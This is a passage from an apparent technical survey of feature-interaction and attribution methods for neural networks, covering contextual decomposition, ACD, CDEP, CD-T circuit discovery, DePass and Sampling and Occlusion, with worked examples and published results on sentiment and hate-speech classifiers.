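2. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the network's output from the list of kept features, and compute the trees' interaction scores exactly. This is fast because two features can only interact in a tree if they lie on the same path from root to leaf.
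3. Optionally, estimate the interactions in the remaining error, v(S) minus the trees' prediction, with the SHAP-IQ formula, and add them to the trees' scores.

Without the correction in step 3, the scores describe only the trees and miss any interaction the trees failed to learn. The correction makes the estimates exact once the sample includes every masked input. But it also brings back the noise of SHAP-IQ, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the sample is much larger than n^(k−1), where k is the highest order of interest.

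ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier estimators at both small and large budgets across 54 datasets, and its uncorrected version works with more than 1,000 features. The comparison may favor ProxySHAP because many of the tabular models being explained were ensembles of trees, which other trees can easily imitate. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the advantage also held for transformers and graph networks.

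Checking any estimator against exact values is still difficult for large networks. Thies and colleagues evaluated every masked input only for problems with up to 25 features. For larger problems, they used models whose structure allows an exact answer. They had no exact answer for CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, where each example had 60 to 72 image patches and words, so they tested how well the scores predicted the network's behaviour as they inserted and deleted features. The uncorrected version of ProxySHAP did best on this test, and the correction made the computation about ten times slower without improving the result.

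## Contextual decomposition: tracing a phrase's share through the network

Contextual decomposition splits every intermediate result in a network into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that comes from everything else, then carries both parts forward to the output. It leaves the input unchanged, whereas an interaction index compares the network's outputs on many masked inputs. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced the method for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a standard type of network for text at the time.

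### Splitting the states of an LSTM

An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time. It carries two lists of numbers from word to word: the cell state c, which works as a memory, and the hidden state h, which feeds into the next step and, after the last word, into the classifier. For a word with embedding x (the list of numbers that represents the word), the network computes

f = σ(W_f x + V_f h_prev + b_f)

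i = σ(W_i x + V_i h_prev + b_i)

g = tanh(W_g x + V_g h_prev + b_g)

o = σ(W_o x + V_o h_prev + b_o)

c = f ⊙ c_prev + i ⊙ g

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

Each W and V is a matrix of learned weights, each b is a learned constant (a bias), and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i controls how much of the new material g enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory appears in h.

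Murdoch and colleagues write each state as a sum, h = β + γ and c = β^c + γ^c. The β parts hold what comes from the phrase alone. The γ parts hold everything that involves the context, including the phrase's interactions with it. All four start at zero, and the method updates them at every word:

1. Split each of f, i and g into a sum of contributions from the current word, from β, from γ and from the bias.
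2. Multiply out f ⊙ c_prev and i ⊙ g, which turns each into a sum of small products.
3. Put each product into β^c or γ^c.
4. Split tanh(c) into a part from β^c and a part from γ^c, and multiply both by o to get the new β and γ.

After the last word, the classifier multiplies h by a weight matrix W to get the logits. Since Wh = Wβ + Wγ, the phrase's score is Wβ.

Step 1 is the difficult one, because σ of a sum is not the sum of the σ's. Murdoch and colleagues therefore give each term its Shapley value, averaging over all the orders in which the terms can be added. For two terms, the contribution of the first is

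L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

A gate has at most four terms, so there are at most 24 orders and no need for sampling. Murdoch and colleagues got better results by always putting the bias first, which leaves at most six orders. The bias's contribution is then the value the gate would have with no other input, and the other contributions are changes from that value.

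Suppose a forget gate receives 2 from the phrase, −1 from the context, nothing from the current word, and a bias of 0. Its value is σ(1), about 0.73. The bias contributes σ(0) = 0.5. The phrase contributes 0.38 when added before the context and 0.46 when added after it, or 0.42 on average. The context contributes −0.19 on average, and the three contributions sum to 0.73.

Suppose the memory entry behind this gate is 3, of which 2 came from the phrase and 1 from the context. The gate keeps 0.73 × 3 = 2.19. The phrase's part is (0.5 + 0.42) × 2 = 1.84, and the remaining 0.35 goes to γ^c. If the method simply multiplied the phrase's 2 by the gate's value, the phrase would get only 1.46. It gets more because the context partly closed the gate, and the method subtracts that loss from the context's part.

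The sorting in step 3 follows from the definition of β. A product of two phrase terms, or of a phrase term and a bias, goes to β^c, and any product with a context term goes to γ^c. Murdoch and colleagues also put the product of the two biases in i ⊙ g in γ^c, although it involves no word. When the current word belongs to the phrase, 8 of the 16 products in i ⊙ g go to β^c. Otherwise the current word counts as context, and only 3 do.

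β therefore stays at zero until the phrase begins, and it keeps changing after the phrase ends, as later words pass through the gates. The output gate o is an exception to all this. Murdoch and colleagues leave it whole, because splitting it did not improve their results. Since o depends on every word so far, some influence of the context enters β at this point.

### The split is a convention

Suppose a ReLU unit with no bias receives β = 3 from the phrase and γ = −2 from everything else, so its output is ReLU(1) = 1. The phrase's share of that output depends on the rules used to split it.

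Under the original averaging rule, the phrase adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, since the output then rises from ReLU(−2) = 0 to ReLU(1) = 1. Its average contribution is 2. The rest adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, which averages to −1.

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) replaced this with a simpler rule, which gives the phrase ReLU(β) and the rest whatever remains of the true output. The phrase's part is now 3 and the rest is −2.

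Both pairs sum to 1, so the sum doesn't determine which is right. The two rules treat the interaction differently. On its own the phrase would produce 3 and the rest would produce 0, so the interaction surplus is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2. The averaging rule splits this surplus equally between the two sides, while the later rule assigns all of it to γ. The original method for LSTMs uses both conventions, since it splits interactions inside activation functions equally but assigns every product of a phrase term and a context term to γ. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which uses contextual decomposition to measure how strongly words depend on one another, lists this division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error.

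The choice of rule also affects how much the context changes the phrase's score. If γ were −4 instead of −2, the averaging rule would give the phrase 1.5 instead of 2, while the later rule would still give it 3. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), which introduced SOC, proposed another way of scoring phrases because of this kind of dependence.

### Convolutional networks and hierarchies of phrases

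Singh and colleagues changed the rule because they wanted to explain image classifiers. These are usually convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and often have many layers. Their first attempt extended the original rules directly, and it performed poorly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Scores became unrealistically large in parts of the image that should not have mattered. Besides the new ReLU rule, they adopted two others:

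- In a convolutional or fully connected layer, the weights multiply β and γ separately, and the bias is divided in proportion to the absolute size of the two results. If the results are 3 and −1 and the bias is 2, the phrase's side becomes 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the other becomes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.
- In a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, the position of the largest total determines which β and which γ to keep.

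In a ReLU network without biases or max-pooling, these rules make β exactly what the network would compute with the context set to zero, so the score is the group contribution against a baseline of zeros. The method differs from simple masking only because of the biases and the pooling. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on a real image network, the results looked alike in early layers and diverged in later ones.

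They judged the new rules mainly by whether the resulting heat maps looked sensible. This tests plausibility (agreement with what people expect) more than faithfulness (agreement with what the model computes). On the smaller networks for text and handwritten digits, the changes made little difference.

One run of the method costs about as much as one ordinary run of the network, but a long input contains too many groups to show to anyone. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), the main proposal of Singh and colleagues, selects groups by building them up from single features:

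1. Score every feature and put it in a queue, ordered by score.
2. Take the groups at the top of the queue, along with any that come close, and add them to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word or image patch, and put the results in the queue. The priority of an extended group is its score minus the score of the group it grew from.
4. Repeat until the groups cover the sentence or, for an image, for a fixed number of rounds, and then merge the remaining groups.

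In the hierarchy for "not very good", "very" and "good" first join into a strongly positive phrase, which becomes negative when "not" joins it. Singh and colleagues call the priority in step 3 an interaction score, but it includes the new word's main effect, so it is not an interaction surplus. A strongly positive word can join its neighbour even if the two do not interact.

The hierarchies can still help locate a mistake. In one review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive, ACD gave "a great ensemble cast" a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" a negative one. Both scores are reasonable, and the error appeared only when the two phrases were combined. In a photograph that a network labelled "puck", ACD picked out a hockey player's skates as well as the puck, which suggests the network had learned to use skates as evidence.

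### The evidence from 2018

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains film reviews with human sentiment labels for the phrases inside them, and on Yelp reviews of businesses. They first compared each method's word scores for the LSTMs with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight. On SST, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for Integrated Gradients, and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and between 0.34 and 0.56 for the others.

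This mostly shows that the word scores are not strange. An LSTM is useful because it can treat a word differently in different sentences, so a perfect match with fixed weights would be a reason to doubt the scores. In the Yelp comparison, Integrated Gradients produced unusable numbers for about 6% of the reviews.

The better-known test uses phrases whose sentiment differs from that of their surroundings. "Used to be my favorite" is negative, but "favorite" is strongly positive on its own, with a logistic regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The older methods all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues also searched Yelp reviews for short phrases containing a part with strongly opposite sentiment. The older methods gave positive and negative parts nearly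 identical distributions of scores, while contextual decomposition clearly separated them.

They found the same pattern for longer passages in SST. They took phrases that covered between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, then measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. On a scale where 0 means no separation in the right direction and 1 means complete separation, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, plain gradients 0.61, leave-one-out (replacing a word with zeros) 0.58, and Integrated Gradients 0.33.

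The other methods may still describe the model accurately despite their low scores. Leave-one-out measures how the prediction changes when a word is removed from the full sentence, and removing "favorite" from "used to be my favorite" may well make it less of a complaint. The test favours methods that score a phrase apart from its context. That is the stated aim of contextual decomposition, and its results are good for that purpose.

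The negation test comes closest to measuring interactions. For phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", Murdoch and colleagues computed

score(whole phrase) − score(negation) − score(negated part)

This has the form of an interaction surplus with v(none) = 0, except that all three scores are computed on the complete sentence instead of on masked inputs. The scores for negations that turn a phrase positive were clearly separate from the scores for negations that turn one negative, and both groups lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. Leave-one-out was the only other method in the comparison that could produce such scores, and its two groups overlapped around zero.

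Singh and colleagues tested ACD with eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class. The students saw explanations of two networks, one with some of its weights randomly shuffled, and had to pick the more accurate network. On SST they beat chance only with ACD and plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. On ImageNet they beat chance only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was not significant either. The students also ranked ACD highest for increasing their trust in a network, with an average of 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet. The group was too small to support firm conclusions, and trust is again a matter of plausibility.

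Singh and colleagues also tested stability under adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that alter the network's prediction. The order in which ACD added pixels to its hierarchy remained similar after five kinds of attack on handwritten digits, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when they built the hierarchy with occlusion scores. They interpret this as a sign that ACD ignores spurious noise. But the attacks changed the network's prediction, so an explanation that changes little may not capture why.

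### Penalising explanations during training

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used the scores to change networks instead of only describing them. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ |score(S) − target(S)|

The sum runs over feature groups S for which the user knows what the score should be, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A group that should not matter has a target score of zero.

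Contextual decomposition suits this purpose because it computes its scores in a forward pass, so ordinary training methods can adjust them. Earlier methods penalised gradients, which requires taking the gradient of a gradient and at least doubles the memory needed.

In the skin cancer dataset from Rieger and colleagues' main experiment, about half of the benign images show a colourful patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant images do, so a network can learn to look for patches. They penalised any score on the patches. On test images without patches, the F1 score (which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct) rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Removing the images with patches from the training data gave 0.59, so the penalty had only a small advantage over the obvious fix.

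A toy experiment with handwritten digits showed a larger effect. Each digit had its own colour during training, and the test inverted the colours. A normally trained network relied on colour and got 0.2% of the test digits right. A single pixel can reveal colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels but not those of groups of pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0%. Two gradient-based penalties reached 0.2% and 10.0%, and 10.0% is no better than guessing. In an easier version, where a grey patch in the corner of the image indicated the correct class, all three penalties reached at least 97%.

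They also added misleading words to SST. When "he" and "she" indicated the sentiment during training, the penalty raised accuracy on unbiased test sentences containing those words from 64.2% to 78.0%.

These experiments are stronger evidence for the scores than heat maps are. Pushing the scores down made the networks rely less on the penalised features on new data, so the scores must track something the networks use. The effect was only partial, since a network that had fully switched from colour to shape would have got nearly every digit right, rather than 31%.

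One drawback is that every type of layer needs its own decomposition rule. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) raised this objection to CDEP and warned that networks built on attention might be difficult or impossible to handle. Attention is the central operation of transformers, which soon replaced LSTMs for most work with text.

### Transformers

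Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, supplied the missing rules and named the result CD-T. An attention head moves information between positions in a text. It multiplies a "query" from one position by "keys" from the others, turns the results into weights that sum to 1 with the softmax function, and uses the weights to average a set of "values". Queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so the proportional bias rule applies to them. The rest follows a simple pattern:

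β_scores = β_key · β_query / √d

β_weights = softmax(β_scores)

β_output = β_weights × β_value

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and at each step γ is the true value minus β. Products that mix phrase and context therefore count toward γ, as they do in the LSTM. Softmax is handled the same way as ReLU in ACD.

This can produce attention weights that the head never used. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 2 and 3, which softmax turns into weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the phrase contributes 2 to the first score and 0 to the second, its β weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The method then puts most of the weight on the first position when it combines the phrase's values, although the model put most of it on the second.

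*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the attention weights from the actual run and applies them to every component of the input, so the components always sum to the model's true internal state. The drawback is that a phrase gets no credit for changing where the model attends. In the transformer's other layers, *DePass* uses a softmax to divide each unit's actual output among the components. In the ReLU example above, this gives the phrase 0.99 and the rest 0.01, a third answer for the same activation. Because softmax shares are always positive, a component that lowered a unit's activation still gets a small part of that unit's output.

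The scores from DePass can still be useful. Hong and colleagues put false statements into factual prompts, which cut the accuracy of the language model Llama-2-7b from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the words that DePass linked to an internal signal of untruthfulness raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier masking method. The earlier method did better in some other cases, including both Qwen2 models on a set of misleading multiple-choice questions.

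#### Finding circuits

CD-T can also start from a part of the network instead of a phrase. The first version of the paper, *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (2024), covers combinations of input features as well as internal components, but most of the later work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a task, such as completing "Anna and Ben went out, and Anna gave a book to" with "Ben".

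To score an attention head, Hsu and colleagues set γ to the head's average output over a set of reference texts and β to its deviation from that average on the current text. They carry both forward to the model's output and keep the heads with the largest effect. They then treat those heads as targets and search for earlier heads that affect them, measuring relevance as the size of β divided by the size of γ at the target. They stop when the collected heads perform about as well as the full model or when adding more no longer helps.

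Hsu and colleagues tested this on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. The scores ranked heads in the manual circuits above other heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 97%, where chance is 50%. The search took seconds, compared with hours for ACDC, an established method that swaps activations one connection at a time. Edge attribution patching, a faster approximation, took about as long as CD-T and was slightly less accurate on two of the three tasks. CD-T needed fewer heads than edge attribution patching to match the full model's performance, but the manual circuits did better than circuits of the same size from either method.

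The relevance measure ignores signs, so a head that works against the correct answer can rank as highly as one that supports it. Hsu and colleagues point out that this helps to find heads with a negative effect, which other methods often miss. It is less helpful for finding the heads that make a model succeed.

Many rival methods need pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail under study. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists contextual decomposition among the ways to avoid this and proposes another, which uses gradients from paraphrased prompts. That method performed about as well as edge attribution patching or better on twelve tasks, but the paper did not test CD-T. The original CD-T did not avoid the problem entirely. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) notes that CD-T's averages came from altered prompts, for example with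 the names swapped, which are hard to write for ordinary text.

Nur'aini and colleagues instead average over ordinary examples, with equal numbers from each class. They also give the relevance score a sign by measuring how far a head's β points towards the correct label and away from the others. They used this method to find the heads that two small Llama models use for Indonesian sentiment classification. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the circuit had about 63 of the 512 heads. Replacing their outputs with averages lowered accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for the same number of random heads outside the circuit. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the drop was 54% for the circuit and 4% for random heads. But it was 31% for the heads that CD-T ranked as least relevant, so the ranking does not reliably separate important heads from unimportant ones.

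Nur'aini and colleagues then adapted the models to four related languages with little training data by updating only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers, about 2.4% of the parameters. This was competitive with updating the whole model, and it most consistently preserved performance in Indonesian and on related tasks. Updating heads outside the circuit sometimes improved accuracy in the new language just as much. They suggest that training can make use of heads that previously did little for the task.

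## Sampling and Occlusion: scoring a phrase across many contexts

Contextual decomposition is meant to isolate what a phrase contributes on its own, but the phrase's score still changes when the surrounding words change. Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) addresses this by placing the phrase in many contexts and averaging its effect. Xisen Jin and colleagues introduced SOC in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, along with Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), which does the averaging inside the network.

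### Non-additivity and context independence

Jin and colleagues want phrase scores to have two properties. Non-additivity means a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores, so it can reflect interactions between the words. Context independence means a phrase's score stays the same when the words around it change.

They need the second property because of how they measure the interaction between two neighbouring phrases:

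interaction(p₁, p₂) = score(p₁p₂) − score(p₁) − score(p₂)

This formula equals the interaction surplus only if the score of p₁ does not depend on p₂ and vice versa. Occlusion, which replaces a phrase with padding and records how much the output falls, does not meet this condition. In "not very bad", occlusion gives "very" a score of 1 − 2 = −1, "bad" a score of 1 − 0 = 1, and "very bad" a score of 1 − 0 = 1. The formula then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the actual surplus of "very" and "bad" after "not" is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1. Occlusion always gets the sign wrong in this way because it scores each phrase while the other is still present.

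Contextual decomposition loses context independence at the activation functions, where it averages the effect of the phrase's part, β, with and without γ, the part from the rest of the sentence. The phrase's contribution to a ReLU unit with β = 3 was therefore 2 when γ was −2 and 1.5 when γ was −4.

The agglomerative version (ACD) has a ReLU rule that doesn't use γ, but the context still affects the phrase's part through the linear layers, where the phrase's share of the bias depends on the size of the other part. In the earlier example, the phrase's part would fall from 4.5 to 4 if the rest contributed −3 instead of −1.

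### How SOC computes a score

Jin and colleagues define the N-context independent importance of a phrase as the fall in output from masking the phrase, averaged over possible replacements for the N words on each side of it:

score(p) = E[ s(sentence with new neighbours) − s(same sentence with p masked) ]

Here s is the model's output before it is converted to a probability, and E is the average over replacements. Words further away keep their original values. If N is large enough to cover the whole sentence, only the phrase remains from the original.

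The replacements could come from real sentences that contain the phrase. That works fairly well for single words, but most longer phrases occur too rarely. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a language model on the classifier's training text and drew the replacements from it. SOC has four steps:

1. Remove the N words on each side of the phrase.
2. Let the language model fill the gaps, given the phrase and the remaining words.
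3. Run the classifier on the new sentence, run it again with padding in place of the phrase, and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K samples, and average the differences.

Suppose the language model samples three contexts for "bad" in "not very bad", namely "not", "very" and an empty context. Adding "bad" changes the output from 0 to 2 after "not", from 0 to −6 after "very", and from 0 to −4 in the empty context. The SOC score of "bad" is the average of these changes, (2 − 6 − 4)/3 = −2.67, whereas occluding "bad" in the actual phrase gives a score of +1.

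The SOC score no longer depends on this particular sentence, but it depends on the language model. If two of the three draws were "not" and the third had no other word, the score would be (2 + 2 − 4)/3 = 0. A language model trained on reviews that often contain "not bad" would therefore make the score for "bad" less negative. The score also varies with the contexts sampled. If the three contexts in the example are equally likely, its standard error is about 0.76 with 20 samples and 1.5 with five.

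Scoring a phrase takes 2K runs of the classifier, or 40 when K = 20. Scoring every phrase in a binary parse tree of a 20-word sentence takes about 1,500 runs, but SOC works with any classifier because it only needs the outputs.

### SCD: averaging at each activation

SCD keeps the general scheme of contextual decomposition and changes the rule for activation functions:

β′ = E[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)]

Here σ is the activation function and β′ is the phrase's part of its output. The average runs over values of γ from different contexts, so the γ of the actual sentence no longer decides the result. To compute it, SCD

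1. draws K contexts from a language model, as SOC does
2. runs the classifier on each new sentence and records the input h to every activation function
3. carries β through the network once, replacing it at each activation with the average of σ(h) − σ(h − β) over the recorded inputs.

Take the ReLU unit with β = 3 again, and suppose the samples give γ values of −2, 0 and 2. The phrase adds 1 − 0 = 1 in the first case, 3 − 0 = 3 in the second and 5 − 2 = 3 in the third. SCD averages these, so the phrase's score is 7/3, or about 2.33.

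SOC removes the phrase from the input, while SCD subtracts the phrase's contribution from each activation. SCD therefore needs access to the network's internals and a rule for each type of layer. Transformers complicate this because softmax and layer normalisation divide by a quantity that depends on many values at once. Jin and colleagues got better results for short phrases when they did not decompose that divisor.

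### Building a hierarchy

Both methods can score the phrases in an existing parse tree or, if there isn't one, use the clustering procedure from ACD. In one negative film review, SOC showed that BERT treated "a breath of fresh air" as positive. In another, SOC and SCD detected the contrast introduced by "but", while contextual decomposition and GradSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, did not.

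The hierarchies can also suggest general rules that a classifier has learned. Context independence is useful here because a rule should hold in more than one sentence. Jin and colleagues applied SCD to an LSTM trained on TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other entities in a sentence. For a sentence about siblings, clustering identified "a sister" followed by a person's name as the evidence. SOC found similar patterns, such as "chief engineer of the" followed by an organisation, for the relation between an organisation and its senior staff.

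### The effect of N and K

Jin and colleagues used N = 10 and K = 20 to balance performance and computing time. To study the two settings, they explained BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with only positive and negative labels. They compared the word scores with the coefficients of a linear model and the phrase scores with human sentiment ratings.

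More samples generally improved the match. Increasing N helped at first and then made little difference. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that words rarely interact with distant words, but they also suggest that the quality of the language model may have limited the results. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also provides little evidence about long distances, since N = 10 already replaces all the other words when the phrase is in the middle of a 20-word sentence.

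Sampling the neighbours also gave a better match than replacing them with padding. This comparison matters because padding the whole context is simpler and gives the group's contribution against the baseline, which is what ArchAttribute reports. But the linear model gives a word the same coefficient in every sentence, so the word test favours scores that average over contexts. The result is therefore good evidence that SOC recovers a phrase's typical sentiment, but weaker evidence about how the network used the phrase in a particular review.

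Another experiment shows more directly why scoring phrases in isolation can mislead. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary sentences plus single words with reversed labels, which did not reduce its accuracy on sentences. When they fed it single words and used the outputs as scores, the correlation with the linear model's coefficients was −0.38, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary LSTM. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60. The single-word outputs did not explain how this LSTM behaved on sentences, even though they accurately described what it computed for single words.

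SOC still produces some unnatural text because it replaces the phrase with padding. Jin and colleagues suggest sampling words for the phrase's position too, but they found no evidence that this improved the scores.

### Human trust rankings

Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much each made them trust the model, with 4 points for the best and 1 for the worst. For BERT on SST-2, SOC had the highest average, significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD came first, well ahead of contextual decomposition and of feeding the phrase to the model alone (p < 10⁻⁶ for both).

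The paper does not state how many people took part. The rankings also measure plausibility. People may trust an explanation that labels "bad" as negative because it matches their own reading, even in a sentence where "bad" raised the model's output.

### Average behaviour and the actual sentence

That mismatch is the main drawback of context independence. In "not very bad", SOC gives "bad" a score of −2.67, although "bad" raised the output by 1. One could therefore object that SOC explains how the model generally treats a phrase (a global explanation) when the user wanted to know about one prediction.

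Jin and colleagues reply that a hierarchy of such scores still explains a single prediction. The hierarchy contains the phrases of the input sentence and shows how the prediction builds up from them. The whole sentence, at the top, has no neighbours to replace, so its score is the actual change from the baseline.

In the running example, "very bad" contributes 1 after "not" and −6 by itself, for an average of −2.5. The whole phrase, "not very bad", scores 1. The score is negative up to "very bad" and turns positive when "not" is added, which is a fair account of the prediction.

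The size of the interaction is harder to read from the hierarchy. If the sampled contexts for "not" are "very", "bad" and no other word, its score is (0 + 6 + 0)/3 = 2. The interaction formula then gives 1 − 2 + 2.5 = 1.5 for "not" and "very bad", whereas their surplus against the padding baseline is 1 − 0 + 6 + 0 = 7. The results differ because the average score of "not" already includes some of its usual effect on words like "bad". So although sampling makes scores independent of the actual neighbours, the differences between those scores are not interaction surpluses.

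One remedy is to hold some words fixed while sampling the others, which Jin and colleagues illustrate with "not very interesting". With "not" fixed, both "interesting" and "very interesting" have negative contributions. In "not very bad", fixing "not" gives "bad" a score of 1 when "very" is present and 2 when it is absent, or 1.5 on average. This average has the same sign as the effect of "bad" in the sentence. However, the user has to know in advance which words to fix.

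In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) explain a BERT classifier's prediction for a misogynous tweet with three offensive words. SOC gave the words similar scores of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.29. Erasing the third word lowered the predicted probability by 0.13, but erasing either of the others changed it by less than 0.01. Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the scores of the first two words were not faithful.

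That conclusion may be too harsh. If any one of several insults is enough to trigger the classifier, erasing one will change little even though the classifier responds to all of them. Erasing one word at a time therefore can't distinguish a redundant insult from an irrelevant word. SOC can detect the insult because some of its sampled contexts contain no other insult.

SOC did better on "You are a smart woman", which the classifier wrongly labelled misogynous. SOC gave "woman" by far the largest score, and erasing that word lowered the probability by 0.48. Attanasio and colleagues recommend SOC and SHAP for this task over the gradient methods they tried, but they based this on worked examples that they judged against their own expectations.

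Methods for large language models often start from the actual input instead. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) reviews ways to measure how passages in a prompt affect the model's response. Several leave out passages and observe the effect, without replacing the remaining text with samples. This suits someone who wants to know which document led to a particular answer, because an average over other possible prompts would be of little use.

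### Distant words and separated phrases

The score is also independent only of context inside the sampling window. With N = 10, a phrase such as "I doubt that" 15 words before the scored phrase stays in every sample and can affect every score. A larger window solves this in principle, but the language model then has to generate more words from less of the original text.

SOC is also restricted to contiguous phrases. The clustering procedure from Singh and colleagues extends a phrase by one adjacent word at a time, so in "not very bad" it cannot isolate "not … bad", the pair with the largest interaction dividend. It can only show the effect of "not" on "very bad" as a whole.

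Other hierarchical methods have had the same problem. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build hierarchies, criticises the earlier method HEDGE for neglecting interactions between separated words. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) lets any words join a group, but this requires about n² attribution scores for a text of n words, which takes a lot of computation if each score needs many samples.

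### Training hate-speech classifiers with SOC

Average behaviour is what matters when a classifier has a general bias. Hate-speech classifiers often react to words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black" in harmless text, because these words are common in the hateful posts they learn from. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used SOC to measure and reduce this bias.

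They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and averaged each word's SOC scores over the test posts. The 20 highest-scoring words included "Muslim", "Jews" and "mosques" alongside slurs. They then compiled a list of 25 group identifiers from the strongest features of a simpler linear classifier, and added a penalty to BERT's training:

loss = prediction error + α × Σ score(w)²

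The sum runs over the group identifiers w in a post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier work had penalised contextual decomposition scores in much the same way. To save time, Kennedy and colleagues used five samples and a five-word window during training, instead of the 20 samples and 20-word window they used for analysis. Training still took about four times as long as usual.

The penalty should still let the classifier use the combination of an identifier and an insult. Penalising ordinary occlusion scores discourages any effect of the identifier in the actual post, including a useful interaction with the insult. The SOC penalty applies to the average effect across contexts, so an identifier can still raise the output in hateful contexts if it lowers the output in others.

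Kennedy and colleagues tested for false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers, assuming that none were hate speech. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments. The table shows both sets of results for classifiers trained on Gab. F1 measures how well the classifier detects hateful posts on Gab, and news accuracy is the share of articles it correctly left unflagged.

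| Training method | F1, original | News accuracy, original | F1, replication | News accuracy, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without a penalty | 67.9% | 77.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Identifiers removed from the text | 63.4% | 89.8% | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1% | 89.4% | 56.5% | 90.2% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% | 64.2% | 74.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7% | 90.1% | not run | not run |

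In the original results, the stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the identifiers did, with a smaller loss of F1. The weaker penalty had the highest F1 in both studies, though its lead over ordinary BERT was small compared with the variation between training runs. When Kennedy and colleagues checked the SOC scores again after training, "Muslim" had fallen 1,855 places in the ranking of words, while "blamed" and "poisoned" had risen by about 300 each.

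The advantage was less consistent on other data. For classifiers trained on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues reported that the stronger penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%, but Purohit and colleagues found a slight fall, from 91.9% to 90.9%. On a Twitter dataset that Purohit and colleagues added, the SOC penalty raised F1 from 51.6% to 66.4%, but the simpler occlusion penalty reached 69.1%.

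Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test of the SOC penalty in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. They measured how well classifiers separated hateful from harmless sentences that mentioned the same group, on a scale where 50% is chance. For classifiers trained on English tweets about women, the penalty raised this measure from 71.0% to 78.1% but lowered a weighted F1 score on real tweets from 69.6% to 57.4%. On MLMA, a dataset covering many kinds of hate speech, the penalty lowered the separation measure from 69.4% to 56.2%.

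The choice of identifiers had a large effect. When Attanasio and colleagues left "woman" and "women" off the list, separation on the English tweets dropped to 68.6%, worse than with no penalty. Results also varied widely between training runs. Their own method, which encourages BERT to spread its attention over more words and needs no list, reached 80.1% separation and a weighted F1 of 70.9%. They designed the competing method, and their main SOC tests reused a list that Kennedy and colleagues had made for Gab, so the results reflect the list as much as SOC. Anyone using the penalty still has to know in advance which words will cause problems.

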